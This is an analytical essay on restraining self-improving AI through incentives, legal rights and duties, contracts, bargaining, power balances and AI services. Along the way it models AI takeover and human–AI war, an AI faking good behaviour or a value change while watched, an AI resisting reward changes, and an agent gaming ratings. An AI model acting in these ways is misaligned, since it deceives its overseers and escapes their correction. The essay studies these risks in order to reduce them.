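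*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that AI will be in the last row. It expects a superintelligence to care about very many strange things, many of them open-ended, and to prefer a universe it doesn't have to share. If that is right, no offer humans could reasonably make will make much difference.

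Training affects what an AI wants, so neither row is inevitable, and Shulman's first suggestion is partly a proposal about design. Developers would have to know how to give an AI modest wants and how to check that it has them. That may be easier than teaching it to care about people, but it is still a version of the alignment problem. Even if they succeed, the AI in the fourth row cooperates only while its chance of winning is below 95%.

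### Bostrom on incentives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called such arrangements incentive methods, which put an AI in an environment where it has "strongly convergent instrumental reasons not to engage in harmful behavior". They use Omohundro's theory of drives to society's advantage. Since resources are useful for almost any goal, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid losing them.

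Bostrom listed incentives among the methods of capability control, along with confining the system, limiting its abilities and setting tripwires. EA Forum's *Capability control method* explains that these methods restrict what an AI can do, whereas "motivation selection" restricts what it wants to do. Incentives fit this division awkwardly because they leave the AI able and willing to do harm, and change only whether doing harm would further its goals.

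According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to that chapter, punishment and social repercussions often keep today's agents cooperative, and designers could add a system of rewards. The EA Forum's entry also includes an incentive called anthropic capture, in which an AI behaves well because it suspects that it is living in a simulation whose creators are watching. In Becker's terms, this suspicion raises the AI's estimate of p, the probability of being caught. The incentive would disappear if the AI found a way to rule out the simulation.

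Bostrom thought that such methods must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent. According to IEET, the website of a technology ethics institute, this is because the AI may afterwards have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and may be impossible to restrain. Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats capability control as temporary and turns to giving the AI values that it will keep following when nobody can control it.

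### Obeying the rules and caring about them

The chess program that could gain three wins by stealing computer time shows how incentives differ from values. A penalty of five wins in its utility function was enough to stop it. If a court imposed that penalty instead, with a 0.5 chance of punishment, the expected fine would be 2.5 wins. The theft gains three, so the program would steal. A penalty in the utility function works like a fine with certain detection, because the program always takes its own actions into account.

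As long as detection is good enough, the two programs behave identically, so a long record of good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how a system will behave without it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave well throughout the process meant to teach it good goals, and could conceal its real ones far better than a person could. Strong incentives can even hide an alignment failure that developers would otherwise have noticed in time to fix.

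Incentives have advantages over values, however. People can punish an AI for theft without having to find its goals among billions of parameters. Legislators who discover that they forgot to forbid something can change the law without the AI's consent, whereas an AI that protects its goals will resist a change to its utility function. Threats can also influence AIs whose developers never tried to give them good values.

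Incentives might occasionally lead an AI to adopt a value. An AI that makes paper clips might expect its programmers to shut it down because they don't trust it. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would break the promise once they could no longer shut it down. If it could rewrite its utility function to give real weight to those interests, and prove that it had done so, they might let it run. It might then make more paper clips than if it kept its old goal and was shut down. But this works only if people can verify the change, and until they can, the AI would do better to fake it.

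### Working together or buying time

The case for using both kinds of measure is that each can be too weak on its own and still be useful. Give the chess program a penalty of two wins for theft in its utility function, and a fine of five wins with a 0.3 chance of punishment, which it expects to cost 1.5 wins. These are its options if it wins nine games by staying honest:

| What counts against theft | Value of stealing | What the program does |
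|---|---|---|
| Only the penalty in its utility function | 10 | Steals |
| Only the fine | 10.5 | Steals |
| Both | 8.5 | Stays honest |

Technical measures can also strengthen the social ones. Logs that the system cannot edit make detection more likely, and limits on copying make punishment more effective. Penalties lose their force as a system grows stronger, while a mistake in its values can cause trouble at any level of ability. Because values and penalties tend to fail in different ways, this supports Sandberg's case for including legal and economic controls.

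The argument that incentives work only temporarily starts from the same facts. If penalties weaken as the system improves, its good behaviour must eventually depend on its values alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that much of our limited success in teaching people good values relies on rewards and threats, and that both might fail on an AGI that becomes vastly more powerful than humanity.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein shows that trouble could start well before then. He wants AIs to have reasons to cooperate whatever their goals, and he analyses the prospects for this with a standard model of why countries fight. War destroys resources, so both sides would normally do better to agree on how to divide them. Suppose that humanity and a group of AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and that each side has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 10 by fighting,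 whether or not it wins. Each side can then expect 40 from war, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each.

Now suppose that self-improvement will raise the AIs' chance of winning to 80% next year. War will then be worth 70 to them, so they will reject any peace deal that gives them less, leaving humanity with at most 30. Fighting now is worth 40 to humanity. Even if both sides want peace today, humanity has a reason to attack before the balance shifts, and the AIs have a reason to expect an attack.

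A misjudgement can start a war even if the balance of power stays the same. If the AIs think they have an 80% chance of winning while humanity thinks the odds are even, the AIs will demand at least 70 and humanity at least 40, but there is only 100 to divide. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would have no precedent.

These are simple models, and Goldstein's applies only to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. He compares far more powerful systems to people who step on anthills, because they would lose so little in a fight that they would not need to bargain. But the models show that incentives work best when the balance of power is stable and visible to both sides. Goldstein's recommendations include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. If he is right, social incentives cannot restrain a self-improving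 AI for long unless something also limits how fast it improves.

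## Law, property and contracts as a setting for AI

Human societies contain people with unequal power and conflicting aims, and they keep the peace largely through law. Law lets strangers own things, make promises and live side by side without agreeing on what matters in life. Several writers have proposed extending law to AIs, either by giving them rights or by giving them a duty to obey the law.

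### Choosing neighbours by their law

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that good law matters more than keeping robots weak or giving them the right values. He once asked his undergraduates what sort of future robots they would want, and most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values.

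He compared the question to choosing a country to move to. Someone forced to emigrate would look for a place that valued their skills, sold what they wanted cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, rather than choose by surveys of the inhabitants' values. In the same way, people need not care much what robots want if the robots get it by trading.

Once robots become vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compared people in this position to retirees, who live on what they own and mainly need their neighbours to respect property. Even a small share of a very rich economy might buy a comfortable life.

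*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* points out that an AI that wanted people to flourish would be far better than one that merely traded with them. Hanson argues for law on the grounds that it is easier to achieve. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI, and every system it built, would keep certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson preferred contracts in which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, because so much else would depend on contract law.

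### Why the strong might keep the law

Law protects people only if someone with enough power enforces it. Robots that had become more powerful than humans could keep the law among themselves but stop using it to protect humans, who would be weak and would own resources the robots could use.

Hanson, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, replied that strong groups could already kill or rob weak ones. Short people, for example, could kill all the tall people. He argued that they don't because they would have to coordinate, some of their best friends are tall, and people with blond hair might be targeted next. He gave similar reasons why nobody loots today's retirees.

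The fear of being looted next can strongly deter looting when the victims own little. Suppose robots own 99% of everything and humans own 1%. If the robots take the humans' share, each robot becomes about 1% richer. A robot is better off leaving the humans alone if taking their property creates more than a 1% chance that it will later lose everything in another round of looting.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that law works because a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim of any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to change sides has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach may report them. This mechanism doesn't depend on compassion, so it could also work among AIs that have none.

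The argument that AIs won't join an attack on humans for fear of being next fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, because that AI doesn't need recruits. The argument also weakens if there is a clear line between humans and AIs. Robots might then see an attack on humans as a special case, and their chance of being next could fall well below 1%. The essay therefore recommends that humans and AIs live under the same laws, and it supports a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures that would blur the line. Hanson likewise wanted robots to be well integrated into society and to gain power gradually, respecting the law at each step.

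Some of Hanson's readers objected that genocide has been common in history. His account partly explains this history, since he expects more violence between groups that live apart or differ in culture. But humans and AIs could differ more than any two human groups, so his account is a bad sign for relations between them.

His reply is also weaker for AIs that copy themselves. A conspiracy of a million strangers would probably leak, but a million copies that share a goal have little reason to report one another. They also have less reason to fear being the next to lose their resources, because a copy that takes those resources will use them for the same goal. The exception is an AI like Salib's paper-clip maker, which values only the clips it makes itself.

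AIs could also harm people without breaking the law. A reader of Hanson's reply to Chalmers imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone alive at the time and charge later generations the market price. Ten billion humans would have about 0.01% of the vote. Sharing a legal system with AIs protects people only if the AIs cannot easily change its laws.

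### Contracts and rewards both have gaps

Hanson's scheme assumes that people and AIs can write agreements that cover what matters, but human contracts rarely do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with the reward functions used to train AI systems. A reward function scores each action in each situation, much as a contract sets what a worker will earn for each action. A perfect contract would cover every action in every possible state of the world.

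Nobody can write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a price of $200 leaves things out. It doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found parallel reasons for gaps in contracts and in rewards:

- The designers cannot think of every situation.
- Working out and writing down every rule costs too much.
- Some things that matter are impossible to describe precisely or to check. A court cannot enforce a term about them, and a developer cannot turn them into a reward.
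- The designers expect to know more later, so they leave some decisions until then.

They concluded that mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible reply to every possible prompt.

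Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward function includes nothing about vases. A person paid per box would walk around the vase. They know a court might make them pay for the damage, an employer might fire them and other people would think badly of them. They might also feel guilty.

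To use the same support, an AI would need to predict whether the community around it would condemn an action, and count predicted condemnation against the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not think developers could simply install a list of norms, because the right answer depends on the case. Nobody may care about the vase if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but even the patients who need them may care a great deal if the vase is sacred.

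An AI needs to be able to predict condemnation and to treat it as a reason not to act. If it could only predict condemnation, it might use its predictions to avoid getting caught.

Contract theory also suggests that a weaker reward for what is easy to measure can produce better work overall. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. Similarly, the customer service agent rewarded for high ratings learned to hand out refunds to get them.

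A strategic AI may resist a change to its reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might have to compensate it for accepting the change. For example, a chess program might expect to win twelve games if it steals computing time, but only nine if its designers add a penalty for theft. The designers could offer it enough legitimate computing time to win four more games, which would bring its total under the penalty to thirteen. But a program that expected such an offer would have a reason to make itself harder to correct. Designers would do better to plan for later corrections when they write the first reward function.

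### A game in which both sides gain by striking first

A contract is of little use to an AI that cannot own anything or go to court. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs a few basic legal rights would make people safer. Their argument concerns AIs powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not powerful enough to be sure of succeeding. It does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

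Under present law, an AI is property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets it do so. The AI can pursue its own goals only if it prevents this, and it can expect the government to support the company. An attack that leaves the other side able to recover invites retaliation, so each side has reason to aim for a permanent victory. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with these payoffs:

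| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the highest combined payoff. But if humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing if they don't. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

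The exact payoffs are invented, and the result depends on how they rank. Salib and Goldstein assume that war destroys resources and that attacking is better than defending. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help here, because they already expect humans to shut them down or reprogram them if they can.

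### Why a promise of good treatment is not enough

People could instead promise not to delete AIs or change their goals without good reason. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans would still make the AIs work mostly for human ends, but would treat them better. The AIs would get a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left the AIs alone. Both sides would have a reason to avoid war.

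This works only if the total exceeds 4,000, because the AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. In the original game the total is 5,000. If a one-sided attack brought in only 3,999, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no division of the total would satisfy both.

The promise is also hard to believe. Humans could otherwise take whatever it gives the AIs, so they always have a reason to break it. AIs that expect them to break it face the same game as they would without the promise.

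### How small trades could change the game

Both sides gain from trade. Say a seller has goods that are worth 1 to her, and a buyer who values them at 6 offers 3. If the deal goes through, the seller has 3 instead of 1, and the buyer is 3 better off. But each would do even better by taking what the other provides and giving nothing in return, so without a way to enforce the deal they may not trade. A court removes the temptation to cheat by making cheats pay.

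Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the loser of a war would have no court in which to sue the winner. But they could make ordinary deals that are each small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

In the model, each deal gives each side 3, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

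For law, property and contracts to work as a setting for AI, an AI would need the right to own property, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged it, or they could use threats to dictate terms. Corporations already have these rights, even though they aren't human.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they concern groups of humans with broadly similar abilities, none of which could copy itself or double its abilities in a year.

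### What the trading model leaves open

Trade makes peace possible in the model without guaranteeing it. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side therefore needs some confidence in the other. Let V be the total value of trade to one side, and p the chance that the other side will keep the peace. Keeping the peace is worth p × V, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Peace is the better choice when

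p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | above 99.9% |
| 6,000 | above 50% |
| 10,000 | above 16.7% |
| 24,000 | above 5% |

At 1,667 deals, trade is worth only slightly more than a successful attack, so each side would keep the peace only if it were almost certain that the other would too. Rights make peace much more robust if both sides expect trade to become very valuable.

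If an AI values later deals even slightly less than earlier ones, no number of deals may be enough to outweigh the gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein leave this discounting out of their model and suggest that including it would generally mean only that more deals were needed, but that is true only when the discount is very small. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an attack. For the series to be worth more than the attack, each deal must lose less than 0.06% of its value. A small chance that the relationship will end after each deal has the same effect as discounting, so an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little reason to wait for the gains from trade.

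The relationship must also have no known end. The obvious end would be the point when people had nothing left to sell. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would have a reason to attack at that point, then one deal earlier to get in first, and so on back to the first deal.

Salib and Goldstein think this point might never come. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might need half an hour to do her own tax return. Hiring an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300 still saves her money, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its computers so that it can do more valuable work.

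It depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose the AI can do a repair with one unit of energy and one hour of computing time, while a human worker needs 20 units of energy to live and do the job:

| What is scarce | Value of a unit of energy | Value of an hour of computing | Cost if the AI does it | Cost of hiring a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1 | 100 | 101 | 20 |
| Energy | 10 | 5 | 15 | 200 |

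An AI would hire people when chips are scarce, but do the work itself when energy is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the second case, because the AI would do better to seize the world's power supply, including the energy people need to live, and let them starve.

They mention one rather desperate remedy, a system that would automatically destroy resources the AIs want if the AIs took over. The AIs would have less to gain from an attack, but triggering the system by accident could be disastrous.

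The model also keeps the payoffs fixed, while self-improvement could make an attack take fewer resources and be more likely to succeed. The 5,000 that AIs can win by attacking might then grow faster than their income from trade. Rights would help most while neither side could be confident of winning.

### A duty to obey the law

AIs could also have legal duties without having rights. A reader of *Prefer Law To Values* pointed out that if engineers can build robots to obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. Hanson expected robots to keep the law out of self-interest, so he was not relying on such engineering. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) does rely on it, and argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, but otherwise remain loyal to the people they work for.

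Older proposals of this kind usually involved translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read and reason about laws as people write them, so developers could train agents to follow a much broader set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Their proposal would also place legal duties on the agents themselves.

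At present only people and organisations have legal duties, so a victim has to find a person or company to blame. Suppose a business owner tells an AI agent to increase profits, and the agent commits fraud without telling her. Many crimes require intent, and she intended nothing illegal, while the law does not apply to the agent. If the agent had a legal duty of its own, it would clearly have broken the law, and a court or regulator could order changes to the agent without first proving that anyone was at fault.

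Liability for owners also works badly when the owner wants the crime to happen. An official who plans to spy on opponents might accept the risk of punishment, but would still need people to carry out the plan, and some might refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI "henchmen" that would do whatever their users wanted. A law-following agent would refuse even if the threat of punishment did not deter the official.

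Salib and Goldstein would give AIs rights first and add duties later, because penalties work only on an AI that has something to lose. This is a good argument against relying on penalties alone. It applies less to an AI whose developers have successfully trained it to be law-abiding, because that AI could obey the law even if it owned nothing.

It is a large assumption that an AI can be trained to obey the law. This is an alignment problem like any other, though legislators and courts have at least written down much of what the AI should do. The AI would still need to interpret vague laws as a court would, instead of looking for loopholes. Under a bad government, an AI that followed every law could help to do terrible things, which is one reason to include constitutional limits among the laws it follows.

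### Bargaining over harms

In the abstract of his December 2012 lecture at Oxford, Omohundro suggested that technology based on ideas "like Coase's theorem" could help create a society that supports human values. The theorem derives from economist Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. The theorem holds that, under certain conditions, people affected by a harmful activity will bargain to reach the outcome with the highest total value, no matter who has the legal right at the start.

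For example, an AI might gain 100 by running noisy cooling fans at night, at a cost of 60 to its neighbours. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the AI can pay them 80 to give it up, which leaves both sides 20 better off. If the AI has a right to make noise, the neighbours will offer at most 60 to stop it, so it refuses and the fans still run.

If the noise cost the neighbours 150, the fans would stay off whoever held the legal right. The AI could not afford to buy the right to make noise, but the neighbours could afford to buy silence. The legal right determines who pays, but bargaining determines whether the fans run, even if the AI doesn't care about its neighbours.

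Several conditions must hold for this to work:

- The law must make clear who has which right.
- Everyone affected must be able to bargain, at little cost.
- They must know what the activity will do to them.
- Courts must enforce the deal.
- Each side must be able to pay what the outcome is worth to it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list similar conditions for markets in general to produce good outcomes, including that nobody has market power. They note that most work in economics studies how real markets fall short of these conditions.

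AI might help with some of these problems. Software that negotiated on people's behalf could make it easier for a million neighbours to reach a deal. But people who are not yet born cannot bargain, and nobody can compensate humanity for its own extinction.

The last condition matters most when one side is much richer. In the example of the AIs that want to remove oxygen, hardly anyone would sell them the right to do so at any price. If the AIs already had that right, people could offer only what they owned to keep the air breathable, and that might not be enough. The outcome would then depend entirely on who had the right at the start. A right to cause harm also gives an AI a reason to threaten harm it would not otherwise cause, so that people will pay it not to.

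Bargaining therefore works better for nuisances such as noisy fans than for things people need to survive. Omohundro suggested in 2007 that humans be given special rights, which fits this distinction if those rights include some that nobody can buy.

### Who owes the debt after an AI copies itself?

Every legal arrangement has to identify its parties. This is usually easy with people, but it is harder with an AI that can copy itself, merge with another system or rewrite itself overnight. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player and leave open how to count them, though they note that copies with identical goals might act as one decision-maker if they can coordinate.

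A court would have to decide whether an AI and its copies are responsible for each other's debts. Suppose an AI borrows money, makes a copy of itself, gives the copy everything it owns and then shuts down. If the law treats the copy as a stranger, the lender gets nothing back, and any AI can escape its debts this way. Making every copy responsible for the original's debts would prevent this, but then a thief could steal a copy of an honest AI, use it for fraud and leave the original liable.

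The hedonistic chess program might promise a year of lessons and then rewrite its goal. It would still be easy to identify as the one that made the promise, but it would no longer have any reason to teach.

A self-improving AI might partly be held to its debts in the way a corporation is. A company can replace all its staff and owners and still owe its debts, because they belong to a registered legal entity whose assets a court can seize. An AI could register in the same way and deposit the full amount of a loan with a court before borrowing it. The lender would then get the money back however the AI changed, and nobody would have to decide whether it was still the same AI.

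A deposit works for debts, but it covers harm only up to the amount deposited. It also doesn't help identify which of a thousand copies is dangerous. Someone would have to keep track of the copies to do that.

Another model, similar to Hanson's bequest contracts, is inheritance, in which a successor AI would receive the original's property only if it also took on the original's promises. A successor that stood to inherit property worth 500 would accept if the promises would cost 300 to keep, but if they would cost 600 it would do better to refuse, and the people relying on them would lose out.

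Copying would also let an AI multiply any right that the law gives to each individual, such as a vote or a basic income. Omohundro feared that agents would make millions of copies and use up all the resources, and he thought society would need some limit on offspring. Contract and property rights are safer in this respect, because splitting property among ten copies does not increase the total.

### Should the law limit self-modification?

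In 2007, Omohundro left open whether an agent should be free to change any part of itself, including its conscience. By 2011 he favoured limits for at least the first safe systems. In the abstract of a talk at Monash University, he proposed mathematical guarantees that these systems would run only on specified hardware, shut down reliably under specified conditions and limit their self-improvement "in precise ways".

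Contracts give AIs a reason to accept some limits voluntarily. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will rewrite itself and stop caring about its debts. To break even on a loan of 100, the lender must ask for 125 back, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. If the AI could prove that it couldn't change the part of itself that makes it repay, the lender could ask for just 100. The AI would save 25 by giving up a freedom it might not want.

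Voluntary limits would not restrain an AI that had no interest in borrowing, so the law might require an AI to get permission before making dangerous changes to itself. Regulators would need a way to detect changes inside a computer. A rule that stopped an AI from altering its conscience would also stop it from correcting a mistake there, and legislators could not list every good exception in advance. As with incomplete contracts, someone would have to decide hard cases as they arose.

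Experiments on self-evolving agents show how difficult it would be to decide which changes to an AI a law should cover. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had notes on its past successes and encouragement to use them, although its model had not changed. A law that protected only an AI's code and parameters would not have covered this change, while a law that also protected its notes would apply every time it learned something.

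## Markets and a balance of power among many systems

Any law that protects people from self-improving systems needs someone to enforce it, and nobody can enforce a law against a system stronger than everyone else combined. Omohundro therefore wanted to limit the size of any one entity, though he did not say where to set the limit.

A simple model gives a rough limit on how much power one system can hold before the others can no longer stop it. The model assumes that power adds up, so two systems with 10% each can match one with 20%. If one system holds a share s of all power, and a fraction c of the remaining power would come to a victim's defence, the defenders can stop that system when c × (1 − s) is greater than s, which means that s must be below c/(1 + c).

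| How much of the remaining power joins the defence | Largest safe share for one system |
|---|---|
| All of it | 50% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 9% |

Self-improvement makes any such limit hard to maintain. If a system starts with 10% of all power and doubles its power every month while the others stay the same, it has 18% of the total after one month, 31% after two and 47% after three. A regulator who expects half of the others to help has just over two months to notice and act before the system is more powerful than those helpers combined.

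It is also unclear what to measure. Inspectors can count chips and electricity, but those counts would not show that a system had rewritten its code to do twice as much on the same chips. Ten systems that each stay below the limit are also as dangerous as one large system if they share a goal and act together.

### Making conquest unprofitable

Omohundro also suggested a way for weak systems to protect themselves, which he called "energy encryption". A powerful system might conquer a weaker one to get its free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work. In his Summit talk, Omohundro proposed that the weaker system scramble its energy in a way that only it can unscramble. If the stronger system takes over, the weaker one destroys the key, making the energy useless to the conqueror.

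A standard thought experiment in physics shows how this might work. A box has a wall down the middle and a single gas molecule on one side. Someone who knows which side the molecule is on can let it push the wall to extract a tiny amount of work. Anyone else would first have to find out and record the side, and clearing that record afterwards takes at least as much energy as the molecule supplies. A huge collection of these boxes is therefore a battery for whoever holds the list of sides, but of little use to others. At room temperature, one joule would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ boxes, so the owner would presumably generate the list from a short secret key.

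Suppose the weaker system has 100 units of energy, and the stronger one would use 20 units to conquer it but would gain 30 by trading with it. Without encryption, the stronger system attacks because conquest would gain it a net 80 units, but with encryption it trades because conquest would lose it 20.

The threat has to be believable, though. Once the weaker system has lost, it gains nothing by destroying the key, and the winner may offer to spare it in exchange for the key. The weaker system would do better to make the destruction automatic, but that brings back the danger of an accident. The attacker might also steal the key first.

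A bigger problem is that a conqueror might want more than stored energy. If the conquered territory also collects five units of sunlight a day, then after ten days the attacker in this example is better off than if it had traded. Land and future sunlight can't be encrypted, and neither can human bodies or their food. The idea might help one AI deter another, but it offers people much less. Omohundro himself said that researchers were only beginning to understand the balance between attack and defence among such systems.

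### Civilisation without a goal

Omohundro wanted to keep power spread out and to choose good utility functions. Some of his contemporaries thought that spreading power could largely replace choosing utility functions. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that civilisation is already a superintelligence made up of people, organisations and machines, and that it serves human interests fairly well although no one gave it a goal.

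Part of this view goes back to 1988, when Mark Miller and K. Eric Drexler published a set of papers about markets inside computers. In an ordinary computer, a central scheduler decides which program gets processor time and memory. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should own these resources and charge one another for their use. Programs would pay for any memory they wasted and earn enough to keep running if they did something useful, without anyone needing to know what all the programs were for.

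They also suggested thinking about the intelligence of a whole society by imagining it in a box, with problems and rewards passed in through a window. A box of algae and fish would turn light into chemical energy and ignore most of the rewards. A box with a person in it would solve many more problems, and a box with an industrial civilisation would solve vastly more.

Peterson and colleagues think voluntary exchange keeps this intelligence pointed in a good direction. People normally trade only if they expect to gain, so voluntary trades tend to leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. They say "imperfectly" each time they make this claim, and the qualifier is needed because a factory and its customers can both gain while the factory poisons a river that belongs to neither. Still, they think people would do better to strengthen this process than to replace it with a designed goal,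 because designing one would require answers to moral questions that philosophers have argued about for thousands of years.

Like Omohundro, Peterson and colleagues take the American constitution as a model. Its drafters aimed to avoid tyranny rather than design the best possible government, and accepted gridlock as a consequence. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing", as opposed to optimising, and note that the constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years. Those years included slavery and a civil war, however, so a balance among the powerful can last a long time without doing much for people who have no part in it.

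The comparison with existing institutions has another weakness. Peterson and colleagues point out that large companies and states are superintelligences of a kind, and that civilisation has survived them. But they concede that such institutions are limited by human speed on tasks where one person must finish before the next can start. Companies also depend on people, who can leak plans or stop work at the end of the day.

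They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff, with one system racing ahead, is both likelier and more dangerous than a gradual one, and their proposal does not rely on AI arriving slowly. They argue that developers who can control the first such system well enough to give it a good goal can also stop it from taking over, and should instead release the technology to many parties at once. This would avoid having to pick one goal for the whole world, but someone would still have to align each of the many systems so that it refrains from coercion. The leading developer would also have to give up its lead when that lead is worth most.

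### Exchange needs locks

A market inside a computer works only if no program can take things from another's memory without permission. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat computer security as a condition for everything else they propose. Most of the techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each program access only to what it needs, which limits the damage a hijacked program can do. Their best example of a secure system is seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security.

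A proof is unusual among defences against self-improving systems because it holds however clever the attacker becomes. Most others, including fines and human monitors, get weaker as the attacker improves. But the proof for seL4 depends on the hardware behaving as its designers described, and a manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover the possibility that an AI persuades someone to give it access, though Peterson and colleagues find that degree of gullibility implausible.

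Cost may be the harder obstacle. Peterson and colleagues say that a security mechanism that makes software even 3% more expensive to run is very unlikely to spread. They put some hope in cryptocurrencies, where attackers quickly destroy anything insecure, but their own example is mixed. A bug in The DAO, a program on the Ethereum network, let hackers take $60 million. The underlying network worked as designed, and its users then created a new version in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues consider this a terrible precedent, since rules in code are supposed to be final. The episode also shows that the last defence was a large group of people who agreed about who should own the money.

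### Improvement without a self-improver

Thirty years after the papers on computer markets, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether anyone needs to build the self-improving agent that the other proposals try to contain. His argument is short:

1. Advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks.
2. AI research is made up of human tasks, such as designing training methods, writing tests and laying out chips.
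3. Advances in AI will therefore automate AI research, which will speed up further advances.

This is recursive improvement, but it happens across a whole field of technology. One service might design algorithms, a second might test them and a third might collect user complaints, and none of them has to rewrite itself. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can together do anything an artificial general intelligence could, including developing new services on request.

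Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know psychology, history and engineering, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. It has no use for money or a longer life. The drives Omohundro describes come from long-term goals, which a system with a small job and a deadline lacks, however much it knows. Drexler adds that the people and companies using these services would pursue money and power as eagerly as ever.

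The proposal also separates learning from doing. People learn as they act, but a developer can release a fixed version of a program, collect experience from every copy and train the next version elsewhere. Self-driving cars could pool millions of miles of driving a day this way. Since the released version doesn't change, tests of it stay relevant for longer. Under this arrangement, the customer service agent could not have taught itself to hand out refunds, although a fixed program can still become unsafe when the rules around it change.

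Separate services can also check each other. Developers can ask several systems for competing designs, have others look for faults, and test a component on its own before using it. One large agent that does everything internally has far fewer parts that developers can examine separately.

Drexler does not claim that this makes the world safe. Services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he expects that somebody will build one unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. He sees no sharp line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it, and he leaves the question of when that would happen for further study. He hopes that dangerous agents will come late, when very capable services already exist to help contain them.

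### Would integrated agents win?

Drexler thinks that self-modifying agents offer "no compelling value" over services, but many people who build AI products seem to disagree. Suppose a service sends its experience back to a developer, who releases a tested update every week, while a rival agent changes itself after every task. If conditions shift daily, the service is always several days out of date. Errors also add up when a job is divided among specialists. If ten services handle a task in turn and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless something catches mistakes along the chain.

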